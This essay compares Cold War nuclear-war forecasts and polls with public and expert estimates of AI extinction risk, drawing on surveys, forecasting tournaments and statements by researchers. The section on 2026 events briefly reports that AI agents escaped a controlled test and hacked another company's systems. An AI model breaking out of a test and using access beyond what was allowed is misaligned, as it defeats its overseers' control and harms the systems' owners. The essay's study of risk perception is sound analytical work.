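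The same argument could apply to nuclear war. If a war in the 1980s would have killed everyone, then anyone alive in 2026 must find that no such war happened, whether the annual risk was 0.1 percent or 10 percent. On this view, we can't use the 43 years of peace to tell which figure was right.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this reasoning. He compares it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching no small fish is normally not evidence that the pond has none, because small fish would slip through. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are themselves evidence that there are no small fish. Thomas argues that humanity's long survival is likewise evidence that fatal disasters are rare, because such long survival would be unlikely if they were common.

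Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose survival doesn't depend on it. She sees a long period without a fatal eruption and concludes that such eruptions are rare, much as anyone who saw a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row would conclude that it seldom lands heads. Thomas thinks a person on Earth with the same information should reach the same conclusion. The central question is whether our survival is evidence about the risk or only a condition for being able to ask about it.

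In another of his examples, a researcher looks for ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence that the diet is healthy. But if the researcher picks ten young people on the diet at random and they all reach 100, that is good evidence. The polls are like the second case, because pollsters chose their respondents in the 1980s, before anyone knew whether there would be a war.

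The selection argument has limited force in any case because a nuclear war would probably have left survivors. Suppose it would have halved the number of people alive today. At an annual risk of 1 percent, peace had a 65 percent chance and war 35 percent, but war would have left half as many people to look back on it. If we weight each outcome by its chance and its population, about 79 percent of the people alive today would look back on peace. At 0.1 percent a year, the figure is about 98 percent. If we accept the selection argument and treat ourselves as typical of those people, peace still favours the lower risk by about 1.2 to 1. The ratio was only 1.5 to 1 without the selection argument, so the correction is small.

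### Did alarm help to prevent war?

A warning can turn out wrong because people responded to it by removing the danger. So the forecasts of the early 1980s could have been reasonable at the time and still have turned out wrong.

Nuclear war could have been as likely in 1983 as many Americans thought, even though none occurred, if the danger soon passed. Suppose the annual risk was 6.7 percent for the five years from 1983, which is equivalent to even odds over a decade, and then fell to 0.1 percent. The chance of reaching 2026 without war would be about 68 percent (0.933^5 × 0.999^38), slightly higher than at a steady 1 percent a year. The risk could have fallen for reasons unrelated to public alarm, such as Gorbachev's rise to power.

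The best evidence that alarm mattered concerns Reagan. In October 1983, after seeing *The Day After* before its broadcast, he wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". On 18 November he wrote that Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no intention of attacking. The following June, after reading a CIA memorandum on Soviet behaviour during the war scare, he called the events "really scary", according to Jones and colleagues. He also wanted to meet the Soviets "face to face" because they might be afraid of the United States, according to an earlier posting by the National Security Archive.

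Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's article in *Article Review 1024*, reports that Reagan sought a more stable relationship with Moscow partly because he believed there had been a Soviet war scare. If so, his belief may have made war less likely even if Soviet leaders never feared an attack during Able Archer.

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser at the time, denied that the war scare changed policy. He said in 1988 that Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. According to McFarlane, Reagan saw Soviet fears as either strange paranoia or a pretence, and thought they should not influence the United States.

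The National Security Archive thinks Reagan's diary contradicts McFarlane's account. The entry does contradict the claim that Reagan thought Soviet fears should be ignored, but he could have written it and still have planned all along to negotiate. It is also unclear whether Able Archer prompted the entry, because none of the president's daily intelligence briefings during the exercise mentioned it or the Soviet reaction.

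Soviet leaders also became more careful about foreign aircraft. On 24 November 1983, less than three months after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner, the Politburo decided not to shoot down any more foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. This made one kind of crisis less likely, though the leaders may have been more concerned about the diplomatic damage than about war.

The case that the peace movement helped is weaker. An E-International Relations essay credits the European movements with helping to defuse the crisis of 1983. But the demonstrations did not stop the new American missiles from arriving. By the time the INF Treaty abolished them, Gorbachev was in power, so it is hard to separate the protesters' influence from his.

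Records written at the time could help settle whether warnings prevented a war. The most useful would show a leader planning one course of action, then changing it and giving public protest or fear of war as the reason. Evidence that the same government acted more cautiously in later crises would also help. Forecasters could have made the claim easier to test by saying beforehand which measures would lower the risk and by how much. Without such statements, anyone who wrongly predicted a war could claim to have prevented it.

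Fear could also have made war more likely. If Miles is right, Soviet commanders accepted Petrov's judgement so readily because they did not expect an attack. Perroots kept American forces at their normal level of alert when he knew only part of what Soviet units were doing. Two senior CIA officials later conceded that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with what they called "serious escalatory consequences".

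## How do polls on AI extinction compare with the nuclear polls?

In 2023, a pollster asked the same Americans about the risk of nuclear weapons ending humanity and the risk of AI doing so. More of them were concerned about nuclear weapons, and more thought that nuclear weapons were likely to end humanity. Today's AI polls are much harder to compare with the nuclear polls of the 1980s, because Cold War pollsters usually asked about a nuclear war, which some people would survive, while today's pollsters ask whether AI will end the human race.

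### Both dangers in one survey

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens online how likely each of nine possible causes was to end the human race, and how concerned they were about it. The table gives the causes for which YouGov reported both answers.

| Possible cause | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
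| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The poll used the same respondents, scale and outcome for every cause, which avoids most of the usual problems with comparing results. Nuclear weapons led AI by 20 points on concern and 26 on likelihood, far more than the margin of error of about 3 points. More people were also concerned about a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent) than about AI.

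For both nuclear weapons and AI, about as many people were concerned about extinction as thought it likely. For an act of God, the share who thought it likely was 20 points higher than the share who were concerned. Perhaps many religious respondents expect such an end without dreading it. If so, people could separate likelihood from concern. But the similar totals for nuclear weapons and AI don't show that the same people gave both answers. Among Cold War high school seniors, worrying about nuclear war was almost unrelated to expecting it.

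"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of ending humanity may still say they are very concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible. YouGov left out only the people who had called the event impossible, who made up 10 percent of respondents for AI.

People can also be concerned about AI without being scared of it. In the spring of 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI. Forty-seven percent chose "concerned" and 23 percent chose "scared".

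AI falls much further behind nuclear war when people have to choose between dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick from a list up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which people in Britain named the three most likely causes of extinction within 100 years without seeing a list.

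| Question about extinction | Nuclear | AI | AI figure as a share of the nuclear one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about it (US, 2023) | 66% | 46% | 70% |
| Think it at least somewhat likely (US, 2023) | 70% | 44% | 63% |
| Pick it from a list, up to three choices (US, 2025) | 55% | 16% | 29% |
| Name it without a list, three choices (Britain, 2024) | 42% | 9% | 21% |

Part of this drop follows from the format. A respondent who thought nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change were each slightly more dangerous than AI would leave AI out, however dangerous they thought it was. The British answers also come from a different country. Climate change came first there, at 58 percent, and the poll's nuclear category included other weapons of mass destruction. Still, few Britons thought of AI unless someone mentioned it, whereas half of the Toronto students named war and peace unprompted in 1984.

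### Matching the AI questions to Cold War ones

Some recent polls resemble the 1980s questions more closely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found 73 percent of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent and the median about 15 percent.

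| Type of question | Nuclear, 1980s | AI | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 60% worried "a lot" about nuclear war, December 1983 | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | No: a war against a threat to survival, and different scales |
| Verbal likelihood | 48% thought US involvement in nuclear war likely within ten years, April 1982 | 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, June 2026 (Jain) | No: war against extinction |
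| Likelihood of extinction | About 36% of high school seniors expected nuclear or biological annihilation in their lifetime, 1982 | The same 27% (Jain) | Partly: similar outcome, but different ages and wording |
| Percentage chance | Average of one-third for nuclear war in a lifetime, Pittsburgh, published 1983 | Median of 15% for extinction by 2100 (Rethink Priorities) | No: war against extinction, and an average against a median |
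| Salience | 26% named nuclear war as the nation's chief concern, January 1985 | 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, June 2026 (Jain) | Partly: one choice against two |

The difference between war and extinction matters most in comparing these polls. Most Americans in 1983 expected a nuclear war to kill them, but a person can expect to die in a war that others survive. The seniors' annihilation question is closest to the AI polls because it asked about the fate of all mankind. The share of seniors who expected annihilation in 1982 was somewhat higher than the share of voters who thought AI extinction likely in 2026. However, the statement the seniors agreed with also covered germ warfare.

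The percentages differ more than they first appear to, because they cover different periods. The median AI answer, a 15 percent chance by 2100, works out at about 0.2 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent a year for the Pittsburgh average. But this compares a median with an average, which a few very high answers can raise a lot without changing the median. In 1983, Western Europeans' median answer for the chance of a world war within ten years was between 10 and 40 percent. The median AI answer falls in the same range, but it refers to a much worse event over a period more than seven times as long.

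Fiske was puzzled that people thought nuclear war quite possible but seldom worried about it. Jain's poll shows a similar pattern for AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI likely to cause extinction but did not name it as one of their top two issues, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both. So about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. These figures are inexact because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to end humanity were apparently little more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

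People who rank extinction below other issues may still care about it, despite the "don't care" in Jain's title. A voter who can choose only two issues may pick prices and health care because politicians can do something about them soon. People who expect extinction in the distant future also have less reason to put it first.

### How much depends on the wording?

In September 2026, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent said it almost certainly would, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. The Russian news site 72news.ru reports in *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* that another 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent saw none.

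Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) takes its headline figure from the top three answers. People who see a very small risk also think AI could end humanity, and counting them would bring the total to 78 percent. Only 37 percent thought the risk was significant or the outcome almost certain, and the question did not measure fear. The European Commission's "little danger" label distorted its figures in the opposite direction in the 1980s.

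People who retell poll results can also mix up the questions. 72news.ru reports that 47.7 percent of Americans see a danger from AI, which conflicts with the answers above. The number nearly matches the 48 percent who wanted to pause AI development, so it probably comes from that question.

YouGov tested whether earlier questions affect how concerned people say they are. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned. They had just answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause in AI development, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints that these questions might have frightened people, YouGov removed or moved them for the survey of nine causes a few days later, and again found 46 percent at least somewhat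 concerned.

This suggests the lead-in made little difference, but YouGov changed several things at once. Removing the alarming questions may have lowered concern, while a list of ways humanity could end may have raised it.

The second survey also included a proper experiment on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Respondents saw one of three wordings at random:

| Wording of the question | Support a pause | Oppose |
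|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Supporters' fears only | 61% | 19% |
| Arguments from both sides | 60% | 20% |

Each group had only about 330 people, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. The supporters-only wording had drawn 69 percent support in the first survey, so support for that wording varied more between surveys than support varied between wordings within one survey. The timing, the samples or the preceding questions could explain the difference between surveys.

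Naming a cause affected the answers more. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any particular danger, and 43 percent were concerned. It then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and 66 percent were concerned, even though that is only one of the ways it could end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a specific event above a broader one that includes it. A named cause may also remind people of a danger they had overlooked. In another survey, published by March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. "A technology" covers AI and arguably nuclear weapons too, but the figure was no higher than those YouGov usually gets for AI alone.

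People also gave too little weight to the number of years, as they had in Mueller's Cold War polls. In the April 2023 survey, 18 percent thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51 percent thought so for a thousand years. The share less than tripled although the period was 100 times as long. A constant 18 percent chance of extinction per decade would make it almost certain within a thousand years. The comparison is rough, because the survey figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and 19 percent were unsure about the longer period.

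Plous tested for anchoring in estimates of nuclear war, but none of these polls did so for AI. The median of 15 percent could be just as easy to shift as his respondents' estimates were. The cluster of answers around 1 percent suggests that many people meant "almost no chance", while others gave much higher estimates.

### Who is most concerned about AI?

Concern differed most by age in the April 2023 survey. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older. This gap is 0.61 on Cohen's h, the measure used earlier for the nuclear polls, and is nearly four times the gap between women's and men's concern about nuclear war in 1983.

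Older Americans were as likely as younger ones to be concerned about nuclear weapons and world war. They were less likely to be concerned about AI, and the gap was about as large for several other dangers, including climate change and asteroids. Nuclear war therefore looks like the exception, perhaps because older Americans had lived with the threat for decades. Young people's longer life expectancy can't explain the pattern, because it would have made them more concerned about nuclear weapons too.

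Thirty percent of adults under 30 thought humanity was likely to end within ten years, compared with 13 percent of those 65 and older. The gap was wider for concern about the end of humanity from any cause, at 62 percent to 29 percent. So a higher estimate of the risk explains only part of young people's greater concern.

People who used AI tools at least somewhat often were also more likely to be concerned about AI extinction than people who never used them (63 percent versus 37 percent). The two groups hardly differed in their concern about nuclear weapons. MarketingProfs reports a later YouGov survey in which 49 percent of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent of Americans overall.

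Regular users are not hostile to AI in general. YouGov (2025) found in June that 51 percent of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27 percent a negative one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a bad effect on the country, compared with 54 percent of non-users.

Users seem to have liked AI more and yet been more concerned that it could end humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the affect heuristic. But the evidence comes from separate surveys up to three years apart, and the people who used AI often in early 2023 may have been unusual. Only a survey with both questions could show whether the same people held both views.

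Women and men differ little over AI extinction. In the August 2025 poll, 17 percent of women and 16 percent of men put AI among the three most likely causes. Slightly more men than women chose nuclear war, 57 percent to 52 percent, and men in the British survey were also more likely to name nuclear weapons. Clearer Thinking studied concern about 16 possible problems with AI and found that being a woman had only a modest effect. Its statistical model explained 8 percent of the variation in concern, so most of the disagreement was between people of similar backgrounds.

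Race shows no clear pattern either. In the August 2025 poll, 16 percent of white and 17 percent of black respondents chose AI. White respondents chose nuclear war more often, by 57 to 45 percent, whereas in 1982 black seniors were more pessimistic than white seniors. But the poll included only 145 black respondents, and a fifth of them said they didn't know.

A political gap in concern about AI has opened recently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

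Other polls show a narrower gap or none, depending on the question. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of people on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 26 percent on the left chose "significant risk", compared with 17 percent on the right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that views of AI did not closely follow age or party.

In the August 2025 list, 18 percent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. But 56 percent of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices to use on AI. Reading that poll as a measure of concern would suggest that Republicans worry more about AI, when Democrats do.

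Opinion on AI may have become partisan, as forecasts of nuclear war have, because President Trump favours rapid development and his opponents have reason to doubt that he will restrain it. Liberals' concern could also have risen because of job losses, data centres or distrust of AI companies, without any change in how likely they think extinction is.

### Did the events of 2026 change people's minds?

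In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

YouGov's repeated questions track opinion before this. The table gives the share of Americans who were concerned that AI would end the human race and the share who expected it to have negative effects on society.

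| Date | Concerned about extinction | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| Late 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| April 2026 | | 46% |

Concern about extinction fell ten points after April 2023, when ChatGPT was new and an open letter on AI risk was in the news, and later regained most of that. The November figure comes from YouGov (2023). Between late 2024 and June 2025, concern about extinction and general pessimism about AI both rose, as they would if one feeling shaped both answers. But pessimism had already risen six points by March 2025, and almost all of the increase in concern came after that. News about AI could also have affected both.

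The best survey just before OpenAI's disclosure found that opinion on AI was steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. Across its full samples, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years fell from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error. Individual answers were also fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same months, which shows that opinion could still move on a concrete subject.

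Polls taken since then show at most a small change on repeated questions. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest since March. With 1,277 respondents, the three-point rise could be chance. August was also a poor baseline because OpenAI had already disclosed the breach by then.

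Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But that question could have missed a real change in fears about human survival, because hacking by AI agents need not change what people expect AI to do in their daily lives.

Other pollsters reported growing alarm. YouGov found concern about AI rising quickly among Americans in a survey taken from 18 to 21 September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026), and it reported a similar trend in Britain after the month's warnings (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*). A Pew Research Center survey in late June had already found that a long-running rise in concern about AI in daily life was continuing among young adults (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

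Comparing polls that asked different questions can make public concern about extinction seem to have risen dramatically. YouGov found 43 percent concerned in June 2025, and Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned in September 2026. But YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with. The 27 percent who called extinction likely in June 2026 and the 37 percent who saw at least a significant risk in September also answered different questions, and the June poll included only registered voters.

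No pollster seems to have asked about both concern and likelihood in the same words before and after the disclosures, so we don't know whether the two moved together. No 2026 poll is comparable to the NORC survey that was under way when China entered the Korean War.

The breach by OpenAI's agents should have raised the estimates of people who expect AI to escape human control, because it was evidence about what such systems do. But many people worry more about humans misusing AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News also found more worry about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist or a hostile government with AI might have followed the news closely without raising their estimate of extinction.

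## What carries over to experts' estimates of AI doom?

In a survey published in September 2026, the median AI researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Estimates like this share several weaknesses with the Cold War ones, especially vaguely defined events and missing dates. But the absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the AI estimates are too high.

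### What experts estimate

Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey since 2016, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey. For the latest round, in December 2024, her team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

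The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

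With so few replies, the sample may lean towards researchers who worry about AI. It also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The respondents also disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 percent.

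In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked the same people about both AI and nuclear war. They were superforecasters and experts on various dangers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki. The superforecasters also gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2050. We can't rank the two dangers from these figures, because the nuclear question was about a much less severe outcome and had an earlier deadline.

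In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of about 170, almost as wide a gap as the 200-fold range of results from Hellman's method for nuclear war.

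Individual researchers' figures made headlines in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he considered absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Nanda gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

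| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% | Portfolio |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 3% | Longterm Wiki |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% | Longterm Wiki |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction from AI | 10 years | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
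| Neel Nanda | Extinction | None reported | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | None | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all* |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction | 3 years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, as reported | *Will AI kill us all* |

The nuclear polls were hard to interpret when the question was vague or the answers changed with the wording. Their interpretation also depended on whether estimates followed events or publicity, and whether people acted on them. Anyone can check whether a current AI doom estimate specifies an event and a date, and repeated surveys show how much the wording affects the answers. There is much less evidence on how experts respond to events or act on their estimates.

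### Which event, and by when?

The AI Impacts question gives no deadline, so the annual risk implied by a 10 percent answer depends on the period the researcher has in mind. It is about 0.14 percent a year over the 75 years to 2100, but about 1 percent a year over ten years. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expects people to survive but lose control of their future could give a high answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even the collapse of civilization would not be extinction, because something would still have to kill the scattered survivors.

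Hubinger named both an event and a period, the next ten years. But the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article gave the period as "this decade", which ends in 2030. This more than doubles the implied annual risk, to about 2.4 percent. The newspaper may have confused his statement with one by Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic started the debate. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability.

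Some warnings give neither a probability nor a date. Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Williams's 70 percent forecast applies only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down, so survival after either wouldn't count against it. This is a fair way to allow for warnings that prevent disaster, but it works only if people can agree on what counts as a slowdown. C. P. Snow's 1960 warning had the same problem.

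A precise definition can also set a low bar. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. An expert could expect several such catastrophes and still think extinction very unlikely.

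### Would another question have produced another number?

In 2023, the AI Impacts researchers asked about extinction in four ways. The median answer was 5 percent for three of the wordings and 10 percent for the other. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The median can double without a large effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move it from 5 to 10. The same applies to the rise between 2023 and 2024, when the median doubled but the mean rose by only about two points.

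In the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Grace said that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage. More than a third of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or higher however her team worded the question, though this doesn't show that they are right.

Wording had a far larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two descriptions seem nearly equivalent, and the team that ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap in the first round too, in 2016, when the answers were about 45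 years for all tasks and 122 years for all jobs. A researcher's estimate of extinction by 2050 could therefore depend heavily on which of these descriptions comes to mind.

An audience at a Harvard event gave much higher answers to a similar extinction question, averaging 50.5 percent before the event, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This isn't a clean test of wording, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject. They also picked from percentage ranges, and their question included an extra phrase about "unimpeded" AI development.

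People can also make errors when they report the results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after criticism, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In the 1980s, people similarly confused the share of people who expected war with the chance of war.

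Ten percent may also have become a conventional answer. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18 percent of the explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published polls, which people read too. In the week of Hubinger's statement, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. His phrasing suggests that he was accepting a number already in circulation, which could be a form of anchoring. If so, he and Hubinger did not arrive at 10 percent independently.

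### Evidence or headlines?

The AI Impacts survey came out amid the alarm of September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. The increase in the median therefore can't be a reaction to events in 2026, such as the breach by OpenAI's agents in July.

Coxon's announcement drew 24.1 million views within about two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and other people at AI companies then published their own warnings. They may have spoken out because of the publicity, not because their estimates had changed. Coxon wrote that he had heard senior people express fear in private. For most of the two years before that summer, the pessimists had seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. The breach was both real evidence about what AI agents might do and a sensational story, so separating evidence from publicity is as hard here as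 it was with Cold War front pages.

In late spring 2026, before the breach, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, forecasters and the public to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Asking the same people again in the same words would show whether their estimates had changed, but not whether evidence or fear had changed them.

The participants in the institute's 22-person project tried to deal with that problem in advance. They looked for questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the risk the most. If one of these answers later moves a participant's estimate by roughly the amount they predicted, fear is a less likely explanation.

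Forecasts about AI progress can already be checked against results. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Longterm Wiki reports that experts had given the AI advances that occurred an average chance of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. These averages leave out the advances that did not occur, so anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would score well on them.

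The superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than the experts on at least one measure. In spring 2026 their median forecast was that AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts' was 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Their low estimates of extinction should have risen too if they had depended on slow progress, but a superforecaster can expect rapid progress and still doubt that AI would kill everyone. Success at predicting test scores is also limited evidence of skill at predicting extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that no expert has a track record even on the arrival of general AI.

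### Do experts act on their estimates?

Coxon resigned over the danger. Nanda stayed at DeepMind and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could make either choice, so a researcher's job tells us little about their estimate. Pay and loyalty also matter. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of what she said because the company pays her.

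*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes academics who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". The description recalls Fiske's average American, though it is only one researcher's impression, and expecting AI to surpass people isn't the same as expecting it to kill them.

Surveys show a similar gap between estimates and priorities. In an open question put to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety, but when asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a slower one and another 34 percent a faster one. Yet 51 percent gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. If the same people answered both questions, at least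 17 percent (51 − 34) apparently gave that estimate without preferring a slower pace. They may have thought that a slowdown wouldn't reduce the danger, or that the benefits of AI were worth the risk.

As with nuclear war, how much experts save would be a better test than their politics or careers of whether they believe their own estimates. A survey could ask AI researchers how likely they think extinction is and how much they put into their pensions.

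### Should the nuclear record lower AI doom numbers?

People already compare AI with nuclear weapons, but mostly to argue about priorities. In 2023, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio has also described the current path as "playing Russian roulette with humanity", the same comparison Hellman used for nuclear deterrence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* takes the opposite side, criticizing the framing of the AI Impacts questions and relaying the objection that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination.

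The nuclear forecasts give us a different reason to doubt the AI estimates. Many people sincerely expected a catastrophe that didn't come. Like them, AI researchers are judging an unprecedented disaster with no record of successful forecasts, so perhaps we should discount their figures too.

We can roughly calculate how large the discount should be. Suppose we start out thinking that alarmed forecasters are equally likely to be right or to exaggerate tenfold. At the end of 1983, about half of Americans gave at least even odds of a world war within ten years. Ten years of peace had a 50 percent chance if even odds were right, and a 95 percent chance if the true chance of war was only 5 percent. The peace that followed therefore raises our belief in the tenfold exaggeration from 50 to about 66 percent.

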